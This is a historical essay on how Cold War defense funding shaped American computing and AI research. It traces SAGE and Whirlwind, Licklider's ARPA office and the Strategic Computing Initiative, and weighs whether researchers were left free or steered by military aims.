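# How Cold War defense funding shaped artificial intelligence: SAGE, ARPA and the Strategic Computing Initiative

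## SAGE and the military's part in building computers, 1945–1963

American research on artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that can do what requires intelligence in people, grew up largely on money from the Department of Defense. Historians and the researchers themselves agree on this but dispute how the money affected the work. Some hold that the Pentagon funded scientists and left them free to follow their own ideas. Others hold that military aims directed the research, and the historian Paul Edwards argues in *The Closed World* (1996) that ideas about the Cold War and ideas about computers shaped each other. Most of the evidence comes from three programs: SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the computerized air defense network of the 1950s; the computing office that the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider opened at the Pentagon in 1962; and the Strategic Computing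 Initiative, a ten-year plan for machine intelligence that began in 1983.

This report uses three terms throughout. President Dwight Eisenhower coined "military-industrial complex" in January 1961 for the lasting alliance between the armed forces and the firms that supply them; later writers add the universities. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) is a Pentagon agency that was created in 1958 and became DARPA, with a D for Defense, in 1972. Command and control means gathering information and issuing orders so that commanders can direct their forces.

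### Who paid for computers around 1950

The Army paid for ENIAC, the first American electronic digital computer, because it needed artillery tables faster than people could calculate them. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) estimates that the government funded roughly three-quarters of the computer field before 1960, mainly to meet Cold War defense needs. Private firms held back, and IBM's managers saw no commercial market for computers in the late 1940s. Even in the 1950s, federal contracts funded more than half of IBM's research and development.

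Government spending on computer research was small at first. Kenneth Flamm, in *Military Roots*, a chapter of *Creating the Computer* (1988), estimates that it was $15 million to $20 million a year by 1950. He started from the budget of one large project, MIT's Whirlwind, and its leader's remark that a Navy codebreaking contractor had three times that budget. He then guessed that the two together made up between a third and a half of military computer research, and scaled up. The estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

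### Whirlwind loses one sponsor and finds another

Whirlwind began in 1944 as part of a flight simulator. The Navy wanted one simulator that could imitate any aircraft, and gave the job to MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory, where Jay Forrester, a graduate student, took charge of it. Forrester first tried analog equipment, in which moving parts represent the quantities in an equation. This was too slow for a simulator, which has to respond immediately to the pilot's controls. After hearing about ENIAC, he switched to a digital design in 1946. Nearly all the other digital computers then under construction were calculators for scientific problems, but Whirlwind had to work in real time, keeping pace with events outside it.

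Whirlwind's speed and reliability were expensive. By Flamm's figures, MIT's request for fiscal 1949 came to almost $1.5 million, about 80 percent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget. John von Neumann's computer at Princeton, also an ambitious project, was projected to cost about $650,000 in total. The Navy cut Whirlwind's budget twice. In 1950, with the flight simulator all but forgotten, a review panel concluded that the machine lacked a suitable mission.

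In September 1948, *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers*, by Forrester, Boyd and colleagues, addressed the military market directly. Around the same time, the group sketched a fifteen-year, $2 billion program that covered air traffic control, missile guidance, gunnery, logistics, and command and control. The total was about a hundred times Flamm's estimate of the government's annual spending on computer research at the time. No general had asked for the plan, but the engineers were drawing up military uses because they were about to lose a military sponsor, so it would be odd to call it free inquiry.

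On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own history, George Valley, an MIT physicist on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, visited a radar station and found leftover wartime equipment and operators with hardly any training in air defense. He wrote to the board's chairman in November, and within weeks the Air Force put him in charge of a committee of eight scientists.

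The committee reasoned that a bomber could detect a radar before the radar detected the bomber, and could then drop below the beam. Low flight burns more fuel, but the bomber would need it for only about a tenth of the journey. The country therefore needed many radars, close together, and a computer to merge their reports into one picture quickly enough to direct an interception. When Valley telephoned computer manufacturers about this, they took him for a crackpot. A colleague told him that the machine he wanted was already on the MIT campus and that its sponsor was about to abandon it.

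At that point Whirlwind had five words of random-access memory, which was enough for a trial. In September 1950 an aircraft flew past a radar at Hanscom Field, outside Boston. A device converted the radar signal to digital code, a telephone line carried the code to Whirlwind, and the result appeared on the computer's screen. The Air Force took over most of the funding, and in December it asked MIT for a laboratory devoted to air defense.

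MIT's president, James Killian, was reluctant to take on the laboratory. The Air Force's chief scientist argued that it would help the local electronics industry, and Killian asked for a study first. Twenty-eight scientists, eleven of them from MIT, worked on the study from February to August 1951 and endorsed Valley's plan. Killian also wanted the new Lincoln Laboratory off campus, because he thought secret research was incompatible with a university's duty to publish. The laboratory soon employed about 1,800 people. In February 1952 the Secretary of the Air Force promised MIT whatever funding it required, according to the chronology in *The SAGE Air Defense System* by Jacobs (1986), a veteran of the project.

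Engineers inside the laboratory had considerable freedom. Norman Taylor, one of SAGE's designers, recalled in an account quoted by the National Research Council that his group built a 65,000-word memory without asking the steering committee, using a "pocket of money" for advanced research. This supports the view that military patrons left researchers alone, but only in how they pursued the laboratory's purpose, which was air defense. Nobody there could have spent that money on insurance calculations, for example, which Forrester had also explored as a use for Whirlwind.

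Whether the military steered the engineers or the engineers steered the military is less clear than the sequence of contracts suggests. The Air Force's leaders expected to win a nuclear war by striking first, and many of them saw little use for continental air defense. Edwards credits the engineers with pushing the project through, in a two-way process he calls mutual orientation. *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, Volmar's 2019 Harvard dissertation, questions whether anyone reasoned from problem to solution at all. It borrows a model from the sociology of organizations in which problems and solutions arise separately and join up when circumstances allow. Whirlwind fits that model rather well, since it was an expensive project that had lost its original purpose.

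### One aircraft through the system

SAGE divided the country into sectors, each with a direction center in a windowless concrete building. The centers gave visitors *Sage*, a paper by the designers Everett, Zraket and Bennington that described how the parts worked together. Suppose an aircraft comes in over the Atlantic toward Maine.

1. A long-range radar picks up its echo. A special-purpose computer at the radar site, the AN/FST-2, turns the radar data into digital messages and sends them over a dedicated telephone line at 1,300 pulses a second. Other radars supply the altitude.
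2. At the direction center, electronic equipment collects the pulses until a message is complete and writes it on a rotating magnetic drum. It adds a time mark, because the main computer may not reach the message for several seconds and a fast aircraft will have moved by then.
3. The main computer, IBM's AN/FSQ-7, reads the drum, converts the reports of all the radars to one common map, and links successive reports into a track with a position and a velocity. Dozens of routines for tracking, display and guidance take turns in its memory, each at least once a minute and many every few seconds.
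4. The track appears on operators' screens, which the equipment redraws every two and a half seconds. An operator points a light gun, a hand-held light sensor, at the spot to select it and give it an identification number. Other operators compare the track with the flight plans of friendly aircraft. This one matches none, and they declare it hostile.
5. A weapons director decides to send fighters and passes the interception to a colleague, the intercept director. From the positions and speeds of both sides the computer works out where they can meet, and revises the answer as they move.
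6. The computer sends headings to the fighter by radio. At first a person read them out to the pilot. Later a data link carried them to a display in the cockpit, and SAGE could also steer a fighter's autopilot toward the target, as Edwards (2000), in *The World in a Machine*, describes.

If an intruder crossed into the next sector, the SAGE center automatically forwarded its track to the neighboring center. People made the decisions throughout. Les Earnest, who worked on SAGE's guidance equations at Lincoln Laboratory, described the launch procedure in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a public lecture by veterans and historians hosted by the Computer Museum History Center. He said that no weapon could launch until one officer had designated the target and another had acted on it. He also recalled that the first guidance programs did not account for a fighter's turning radius.

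### Size and cost

Each center held two identical computers, one working and one in reserve, with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes in all. More than a hundred Air Force personnel worked at the consoles. Everett and colleagues put the air defense program at 75,000 instructions, while the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* gives about a million. The smaller figure covers only the program that ran the air battle, and the larger one probably also includes the software for testing, training and maintenance.

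The number of SAGE centers depends on what one counts. In December 1955 the Air Force planned 46 direction centers. Volmar finds that it finished 22 installations, counting a combat center (a higher headquarters that supervised several sectors) as part of the installation whose site it shared. Jacobs counts 23 air defense sectors, 22 in the United States and one in Canada. MITRE, the nonprofit company that took over SAGE's engineering in 1958, lists 24 direction centers and 3 combat centers in *The SAGE Story*, which matches the total of 27 centers in IBM's company history. Two computers for each of these 27 centers, plus two prototypes, add up to the 56 machines that IBM built.

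The 1955 plan for SAGE set aside $1.161 billion to build 46 centers. The National Research Council puts the cost of the deployment, which ended in 1963 with 23 centers, at $8 billion to $12 billion. IBM gives about $8 billion for the whole project, including computers, and Volmar estimates that SAGE consumed $11 billion of public money in all. None of these estimates is itemized, so they may cover different expenses or calculate the same ones differently. By 1962 the program cost $2 billion a year to operate, more than the 1955 plan had set aside to build all 46 centers.

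The contract was decisive for IBM. The company says that SAGE brought in 80 percent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, though much of its total income still came from punched-card accounting machines. By 1958, more than 7,000 IBM employees were working on SAGE.

### What SAGE left to computing

Whirlwind's most valuable product was its memory. Early computers stored data as sound pulses in tubes of mercury, which was slow, or as charges on the face of a cathode-ray tube, which was unreliable. In 1949 Forrester began to store each binary digit in the direction of magnetization of a tiny ring, or core. An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at the electronics company RCA had similar ideas that year, but Flamm judges Forrester's the better design. By 1953 Whirlwind ran entirely on core memory. The rest of the industry adopted cores, which remained the standard fast memory until the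 early 1970s.

SAGE also brought modems, graphic displays and the light gun into large-scale daily use, and it showed that a computer built from thousands of fallible tubes could run around the clock. Its reliability was remarkable for the 1950s, though accounts of the exact figure differ. At the Computer Museum History Center, Edwards put the downtime at one to ten hours a year, while James Wong, who had programmed the system, remembered a reliability of 98 percent, or about a week of downtime a year.

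Whirlwind and SAGE also supplied other businesses with trained people and technology. When the RAND Corporation, an Air Force think tank, took on SAGE's programming in 1955, it had 25 experienced programmers, by Wong's recollection about a tenth of the country's supply. RAND spun the work off as the System Development Corporation, which declined to match outside salary offers and regarded itself as a kind of university for programmers. The National Research Council reports that by 1963 the company had trained more than 10,000 employees, 6,000 of whom had left for other businesses. Kenneth Olsen, an engineer on Whirlwind, used what he had learned there to found the Digital Equipment Corporation, and IBM reused SAGE technology in SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964.

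In SAGE, many routines shared one computer and a hundred operators used it at once, but all of them used the same fixed program for the same job. Lists of SAGE's firsts often include time-sharing, but that term later meant letting many people each run their own work on one machine, with replies quick enough to work interactively. SAGE showed that many people could use one computer interactively.

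### Could it have stopped an attack?

SAGE probably would not have worked in a real attack. In early trials the Cape Cod System, a small test network in New England, tracked 48 aircraft, but cooperative aircraft are easier to track than hostile ones. Earnest said at the Computer Museum History Center that in his first week at Lincoln Laboratory he asked a radar specialist what the system did when the enemy jammed it, and the specialist answered, "Well, we shut down." Edwards added that the Air Force had fudged many of the tests. Earnest is a harsh critic of SAGE as a defense and may have embellished his stories over forty years, but Edwards agrees with him about jamming.

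Even a historically high interception rate would not have protected the United States from a nuclear attack. In the Battle of Britain the defenders shot down about 10 percent of attacking aircraft, the best rate on record according to Edwards, and that was enough against conventional bombs. The Sky Shield exercises of the early 1960s suggested that American defenses would have intercepted about a quarter of the bombers in a raid, but the other three quarters would have been catastrophic if they carried nuclear weapons.

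The centers were also easy targets. MIT had recommended putting them underground, but the Pentagon chose concrete blockhouses on the surface to save money. The Air Force placed many on bomber bases, which any Soviet attack would have hit first.

By the time the network was complete in 1963, the Soviet Union had invested in missiles, which SAGE could not defend against, and the mass bomber raid it was meant to stop had become much less likely. The Air Force had already shut five centers when the last one opened. Six stayed in service until 1983. SAGE's defenders can fairly answer that the country got a computer industry out of it, and the record on core memory and programmers supports them, but this was a by-product that no one had used to justify the budget.

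### From air defense to ARPA

SAGE was not AI. Its program followed set procedures for tracking and geometry. Everett and colleagues acknowledged that people recognized some patterns faster and more meaningfully than any existing computer, and that only people could judge whether an aircraft was hostile or which weapon to commit. But SAGE changed the military's idea of a computer. Officers who had known computers, if at all, as calculators for ballistics now saw people at screens putting questions to a machine and getting answers within seconds. The Air Force, whose leaders had resisted the project, started work on nearly two dozen other command and control systems in the late 1950s. Earnest, who later became executive officer of Stanford's AI laboratory, thought most of them useless.

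In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Early in 1958 the Pentagon responded by setting up ARPA, which would later fund much of that laboratory's field, to guard against further technological surprises. According to the National Research Council, ARPA was to be the Defense Department's own space agency, and it reported directly to the Secretary of Defense so that the Army, Navy and Air Force would not fight over it. Within the year NASA, a new civilian agency, had taken over nearly all of ARPA's space work. ARPA turned to missile defense, the detection of nuclear tests, and research on propellants and materials, and it looked for fields that no service already controlled.

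In 1961 President John F. Kennedy called for command systems that were more flexible, better protected and under firm civilian authority. In October 1962 Licklider joined ARPA to run its work on computing for command and control.

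## Licklider's office at ARPA and the view that researchers were left free, 1962–1975

The program that Licklider took over was sixteen months old and had one contract. In June 1961 the Pentagon had made ARPA responsible for research on command and control. The program started with $5.8 million and a computer, one of four new SAGE machines that the Air Force had decided not to use. The money and the computer went to the System Development Corporation, which had programmed SAGE. That November the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit adviser to the Pentagon, gave ARPA a list of research that might help command systems. The list included pattern perception, problem solving, learning and decision making, all of which AI researchers were already working on.

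Under Licklider the program became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), the main American funder of AI for the next decade. The view that the Pentagon paid for the research while scientists chose it depends largely on this office, where scientists also awarded the funding.

### The argument of "Man-Computer Symbiosis"

Military money had paid for much of Licklider's own research. He studied hearing, and *Extending Interactivity* (2019) reports that the Navy provided almost all the funds of the MIT acoustics laboratory he joined in 1950. He was a lone psychologist among physicists on the 1951 study that endorsed SAGE, and then worked on radar displays at Lincoln Laboratory. Wesley Clark, a computer designer there, urged him to spend a couple of hours a day at the TX-2, an experimental machine with a screen. In 1957 Licklider moved to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a consulting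 firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on the understanding that it would buy a digital computer for him to master.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) argued for a partnership between people and computers, citing a record he had kept of his own working hours. He spent about 85 percent of what he regarded as thinking time getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. When he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he found that no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours calculating to put the results on one scale, and then saw the answer in seconds.

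He argued that machines could do such work better than people, but not in the way people then used them. A user had to foresee every step, hand over a finished program and wait. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way, who spends a day with a programmer and receives twenty feet of printed numbers the following week, after the battle is over. In a symbiosis, the person would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work between decisions and replied quickly enough for the person to change course. Any computer fast enough for this cost too much for one user, so many users would have to share it. Symbiosis therefore required time-sharing, along with better memories, programming languages and displays.

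"Man-Computer Symbiosis", Licklider's 1960 paper, treats AI as the likely successor to the partnership between people and computers. Licklider conceded that machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI who had worked for him as consultants at BBN, instead saw an interactive computer mainly as a convenient tool for writing AI programs. The difference did not matter much for funding, since both sides wanted time-sharing.

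Jack Ruina, ARPA's director, wanted someone to run the command and control program and a small behavioral science program. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), Licklider recalled persuading Ruina and Eugene Fubini, a senior Pentagon research official, that command and control was essentially a problem of interaction between people and computers. Neither Licklider nor a colleague from Lincoln Laboratory wanted to leave his own research, so they tossed a coin to decide who would take the job. At the Pentagon, Licklider said "interactive computing" at every opportunity, until officials who thought he was running a command and control office began to say it too.

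### How the grants worked

Licklider remembered his office's budget as about $14 million, of which the System Development Corporation had $7 million or $9 million. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001) puts the office's 1963 budget at about $12 million, less than 5 percent of ARPA's total. Licklider trimmed the company's contract and had the company convert the surplus SAGE computer to time-sharing. He hoped to support about ten laboratories with the rest of the budget. He thought it took at least $300,000 to keep a computer and its staff going, and he wanted at least one laboratory to have well over $1 million. He also wanted to commit money three years ahead, because he did not expect to stay long.

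A program manager with an idea had to convince the head of his office and the director of ARPA, but no panel of outside scientists reviewed the proposals. Officials at the Office of Naval Research or its Air Force counterpart then wrote the contract and collected the progress reports. Licklider believed that one project had gone from concept to contract in two weeks.

In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989), Feigenbaum, who built AI programs at Stanford, compared ARPA's funding with the National Science Foundation's. A typical foundation grant in the 1960s was $25,000 to $35,000, enough for a very small project. Its reviewers disagreed so widely about computer science that proposals' scores tended to average out in the middle of the scale. ARPA's managers could choose projects on their own judgment, and many of them came from the laboratories they funded. Ivan Sutherland,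 who succeeded Licklider in 1964, had written a celebrated drawing program at MIT. Cordell Green, a former Stanford student, managed ARPA's AI grants for a time and then returned to Stanford.

The first large grant, about $2.2 million in 1963, started Project MAC at MIT. Robert Fano, its first director, recalled that it began with a handshake between himself and Licklider. MIT could decide which groups to include, but Licklider required time-sharing, graphics and AI, and said he would have been very unhappy without a particular project that modeled protein molecules. He told Pelkey (2016), in *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider*, that even the plan for a laboratory that cut across MIT's departments was ARPA's. Minsky's group used its share of the grant for programs that manipulated symbols and searched for solutions by rules of thumb, including one that solved algebra problems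 stated in ordinary English.

At Stanford, McCarthy built a substantial laboratory with its own large computer. He wanted to express everyday facts in mathematical logic so that a program could deduce what to do. Others there worked on computer vision and robot arms. Feigenbaum's smaller group produced Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It was the first expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. Feigenbaum's ARPA budget grew from about $200,000 to $800,000. At the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied how people solve problems and wrote programs that imitated their steps. By Licklider's count, ARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research by 1975, or roughly $5 million a year across all the laboratories.

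### The testimony for freedom

Feigenbaum said his group wrote all the technical content of its proposals, though ARPA's managers might suggest changes to help a proposal through the front office. If he decided halfway through the year that another problem was more interesting, nobody objected. When Dendral began to work, Licklider told him he should be asking for twice as much money. Allan Blue, an administrator at the office, said in an interview quoted by Russell that before 1970 there was "no concern with relevance." Licklider felt little pressure to make a military case for anything. Ruina had missiles and nuclear tests to worry about, and Licklider described Ruina's attitude as benign neglect.

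Feigenbaum found ARPA less intrusive than his civilian sponsor, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which makes these accounts more persuasive. NIH gave his work more money over the years, but it relied on peer review, and each renewal took half a year of his group's time.

Historians have largely accepted this picture. *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012) describes researchers' "free rein" as the essential part of ARPA's contribution to AI. Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, who wrote the standard history of the office, are more careful. In *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, a summary of their findings, Norberg (1997) credits the office's success to its managers, and the freedom he describes, unusual but within the agency's mission, belonged mainly to them. He adds that the office chose its programs to remove bottlenecks in command and control, and that it aimed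 at specific objectives rather than supporting computing research in general.

These witnesses had reasons to remember the period fondly. ARPA had made their careers, and they were speaking roughly twenty years later. Feigenbaum dated the one harsh period he remembered to 1973–75, although letters from the time show that it had barely begun by the spring of 1975. The Defense Department also had a stake in the history. Norberg and O'Neill (2000) distinguish their book, *Transforming Computer Technology*, from an earlier report on the office that they wrote under contract to the department. None of this makes the testimony false, and some of the testimony was unflattering. Feigenbaum, for example, volunteered that outsiders saw an "in" group made up of the students of Newell, Simon, Minsky and Fano.

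A more serious difficulty is that Licklider did not think he was choosing between science and defense. In a 1963 memo to the researchers he funded, which Russell quotes, he wrote that the military greatly needed solutions to the problems the researchers would meet in using the new computers well. He hoped their cooperation would produce the technology it needed. Much later he insisted that this had not been a pretext for getting money. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, similarly finds that the agency gave strictly military reasons when Congress or the services demanded them, but in practice cared little whether a technology was military or civilian. If researchers and the military both expected the same research to serve them, the lack of interference in the 1960s does not show what would have happened if they had disagreed.

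### What Licklider asked of his researchers

Eight of the first nine organizations Licklider funded worked on time-sharing, which the 1961 study for ARPA had not mentioned. These grants do not fit well with his reputation in popular histories as the prophet of the personal, graphical computer. Early time-sharing systems could not support the intensive use of displays that command and control required. Clark, who had introduced Licklider to the TX-2, opposed time-sharing at MIT because of its limitations.

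Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the mouse, had asked for money to build an interactive workstation around a computer in his own laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute. In keeping with this priority, Licklider instead had him connect a display to the converted SAGE machine in Santa Monica, several hundred miles away. Engelbart was puzzled by the request and later judged the first year very unproductive.

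Licklider was probably following an older plan of his own, which came out of SAGE. "The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking," a paper he wrote in 1957 for an Air Force study, proposed a network of centers, each with a large computer that many scientists and engineers would use at once. He took the model of linked computers with people at the consoles from SAGE, but replaced its single fixed procedure with a system that people could use to think about whatever they wanted. He meant to achieve this through time-sharing. So a scientist did choose the direction, as the first view holds, but he also controlled the budget and had taken the idea from an air defense system.

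Licklider's successors could be blunter. In 1966 the office wanted Lawrence Roberts of Lincoln Laboratory to run its planned computer network, the ARPANET, but he declined. The director of ARPA then telephoned the head of the laboratory, which got 51 percent of its money from the Defense Department, and Roberts soon moved to the Pentagon. He told the universities that they would join the network and would get no new computers until they had used up the network's resources. Roberts said that Minsky and McCarthy fought the plan throughout, though they later came to value the network. ARPA could override its researchers, and here it did so for a technical goal with no immediate military use.

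### The 1970s as a test

In November 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." The restriction was an amendment to the defense authorization act for fiscal 1970, named after Senator Mike Mansfield. It applied for one year, and the next act required only a potential relationship, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

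Feigenbaum said this was the first time his colleagues worried about the military relevance of their work. They knew almost nothing about the military, and the justifications they wrote were silly. ARPA's staff began writing the justifications instead and attached them to the proposals without showing them to the researchers. Students later obtained the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and confronted McCarthy with descriptions of his work that he did not recognize. Military language in an ARPA proposal of these years is therefore poor evidence of what a laboratory was doing. Feigenbaum still called the amendment "the end of Eden," because bureaucracy kept growing after it.

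Around 1970 Stephen Lukasik, then ARPA's director, asked what AI had done for him lately. Feigenbaum and others answered with a thick document that presented Dendral as the best example. At a meeting of grant holders, probably in 1972, Lukasik drew the curve of a normal project, which fell to zero after five years. He then drew a horizontal line for AI, which he called his long-term investment.

Meanwhile the agency had begun a program with much more definite goals. In 1971 researchers led by Newell set targets for a system that would understand connected speech within five years. It was to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, accept many cooperative speakers, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of their sentences. In 1976 Carnegie's Harpy met the targets. It knew 1,011 words and understood about 95 percent of the test sentences from five speakers. BBN's system scored 44 percent and the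 System Development Corporation's 24 percent. Harpy stored every sentence its restricted grammar allowed, with the likely pronunciations, as paths through one large network, and searched for the path that best matched the sound. Licklider told Pelkey that the simplest and least ambitious entry tends to win such contests because it is the only one anybody finishes, and he gave speech understanding as an example.

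The agency nevertheless did not fund the planned successor. Licklider later used speech as an example of how scientific and military aims differ in the details. A scientist wants a machine that follows continuous speech, while an intelligence officer wants one that picks out a few critical words. In 1975 the new director of DARPA, as ARPA was now called, asked for the second kind of machine.

That director was George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer. Licklider had returned to run IPTO in January 1974, and at Easter 1975 he described the change in a long message to the heads of the AI laboratories. He wrote that Heilmeier's basic question was who in the Defense Department needed a piece of research and would pay for it now. Heilmeier wanted computers that could read Morse code through noise, detect key words in speech and help with sonar. He also wanted better military software and a real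 contribution to command and control. Total AI funding would stay the same for the time being, but it now had to cover applications as well. He hoped that a civilian agency would take over some of the basic research.

The message is also better evidence of the earlier freedom than any of the interviews, because Licklider wrote it at the time and had no reason to boast. He reported that most defense officials answered "I don't know" or even "nothing" when asked what the $50 million for AI had done for national defense. He added that they really wanted to know "where are the intelligent weapon systems?" They would not have needed to ask if the department had been directing the research toward weapons. Licklider admitted that his office had always had weak connections with the rest of the department.

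The new policy soon affected McCarthy. On August 25, 1975, he received a message from DARPA with a first reaction to Stanford's latest proposal. The proposal requested considerably more money than the agency had available. Headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, arguing that work on understanding mathematical proofs "has small bearing on tangible Defense problems." The sender praised another part of the proposal, in which the laboratory had reoriented its work on computer vision.

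The August message is consistent with the claim that researchers were free in the 1960s. Their freedom was real even though the sponsor could withdraw it, provided they did not limit their plans for fear of losing it, and there is little sign that they did. McCarthy, for example, had pursued formal logic for more than a decade without a military customer. But this freedom does not show who decided the direction of AI over the longer run. The laboratories had grown to a size that few other sponsors would support, so they had to take notice when headquarters changed its mind. The pressure was uneven. Feigenbaum, whose methods DARPA wanted to try on sonar, remembered small budget cuts or none.

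In the spring, Licklider had told the laboratories that he could neither fight the new policy nor contain it from inside the agency. He proposed that they embrace applications and use each success to win more money for basic research as well. In September he went back to MIT.

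## The Strategic Computing Initiative and the dispute over its military aims, 1983–1993

In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year plan to reach machine intelligence by advancing chips, computers and AI software together. It repeated Licklider's bargain, research money in return for military applications, on a far larger scale. The agency promised new machines to the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, and over the decade it spent an extra $1 billion on computer research. The initiative is the strongest case for the view that military aims steer research, because DARPA wrote those aims into the plan.

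The fullest history of the program began under a DARPA contract. In 1992 the agency approached Roland, a historian at Duke University, who worked on it with Philip Shiman. The DARPA official in charge wanted them to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues, but they insisted on also using documents. A later official withdrew the money before they had finished, reasoning that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use a critical one against it. Roland completed the book without the agency's support. He and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's files, and they found many of their best documents in the attics and basements of former employees.

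### Why the program began

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a civilian program to build computers that would use many processors at once to reason by logical inference. The project ran from 1982 to 1992 and produced several such machines, the largest with a few hundred processors, and a programming language for them. By the time it ended, ordinary computers had become so fast that there was little market for specialized ones, and the ministry gave the software away.

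Few people in Washington expected that outcome in 1983. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a book that Japan was about to take over AI, and Feigenbaum repeated the warning to Congress. A senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that his first-year request of $50 million was too small. Cooper had been to Japan and thought its researchers were far behind, but he used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland and Shiman.

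President Ronald Reagan was also raising military spending. Soon after taking office he added $32.6 billion to a 1982 defense budget that his predecessor had already proposed to increase by $26.4 billion. Cooper helped plan the buildup, so he knew there was money for a large new program if he could present it as defense.

Another reason was that Robert Kahn, the head of IPTO, believed that chips, AI and parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, were all ready for rapid progress. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox had standardized the rules for designing chips with 100,000 transistors or more. Conway's students at MIT sent their designs over the ARPANET and had working chips within weeks, and DARPA then paid for a service that made chips for other researchers in the same way. University groups could now afford to try out unusual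 computers, particularly parallel ones.

### Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's three machines

Kahn drew his program as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make faster computers possible, the computers would run more capable AI software, and military uses would follow at the top. He declined to predict those uses. He liked to say that asking for predictions was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find.

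Cooper, an electrical engineer who had run a NASA spaceflight center, did not think Congress would pay for a "technology base." He wanted particular machines with delivery dates. When Kahn went into the hospital for surgery in 1983, Cooper had Conway, a new DARPA recruit, rewrite the proposal. The resulting DARPA plan of October 1983 asked for about $600 million over the first five years and reversed the logic of the pyramid. Military applications would now "pull" the technology. They would determine what the AI software had to do, the software would determine what computers it needed, and the computers would determine the chips.

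This changed the research agenda. Kahn had listed sixteen areas of AI in September 1982, but by Roland's count the final plan concentrated on four, each with a military sponsor. A robot vehicle would motivate research on computer vision, an assistant for fighter pilots would motivate speech recognition, and a system for naval commanders would motivate the understanding of written English. All three would need expert systems.

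The military had less influence on these choices than the plan suggests. Kahn had first proposed an underwater vehicle, but the Navy already had secret programs of that kind, so DARPA switched to a land vehicle and assigned it to the Army, which had no requirement for one. Robert Everett, one of the designers of SAGE, sat on a panel that reviewed the program's military uses for the Pentagon. He dissented from part of its report, arguing that the services needed a better understanding of their own problems more than they needed computing power. DARPA's officials had invented military customers for research they already wanted to fund, much as Forrester's group had done for Whirlwind in 1948. Once the machines were in the plan, though, researchers had to meet requirements and deadlines for them.

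### The critics and DARPA's reply

The best-organized opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an electronic discussion list at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Severo Ornstein, who had helped build the ARPANET, made the group's case with Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman in an assessment of the plan published in 1984 and 1985. They argued that programmers can prepare a computer only for situations they have foreseen, and that testers can check it only in situations they can create. Large programs therefore reveal serious errors in actual use. Nobody can rehearse a nuclear war, so nobody could find the errors in time. They argued that AI did not remove this limit, because people also have to write an expert system's rules in advance. The three concluded that no one should rely on such systems for decisions that could lead to catastrophe.

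The group had reason to think that DARPA had nuclear weapons in mind. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars," a defense against ballistic missiles. In its plan seven months later, DARPA gave missile defense as an extreme case in which "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems."

The critics also objected that the program directed the whole field toward weapons. They argued that a scientist who took its money to study vision or language would ultimately contribute to "killer robots," whatever the scientist intended.

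DARPA answered the first objection in the plan itself. The plan described a recent war in which a computerized radar could not cope with a new tactic. Aircraft approached in groups of four and suddenly split up, and the radar stayed on the middle of the group until it had lost them all. Programmers at home needed several days to correct the fault. DARPA argued that existing computers were dangerous because they were inflexible and that AI was the remedy. It said that an expert system could explain its reasoning and that users could change its rules quickly. Machines would take over routine work, leaving people free to set objectives and make judgments.

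The radar story supports the critics at least as well. Someone had to notice the failure before anyone could correct it, and a missile attack would leave only minutes to do both. When two senators asked Cooper whether a president would have time to make a decision before an automated defense fired, he did not help his case by dismissing the question as hypothetical. According to Roland, Cooper privately did not expect missile defense to work in his lifetime, and he moved as much of DARPA's research on it as he could to a separate Pentagon office. The Strategic Computing Initiative therefore did not become the control system for Star Wars that many critics feared. Its reliability was still in question, and the three applications soon provided evidence on it.

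### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The robot vehicle was supposed to travel 50 kilometers across country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, navigate by landmarks, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need to execute 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, while the computers of 1983 could execute 30 million to 40 million.

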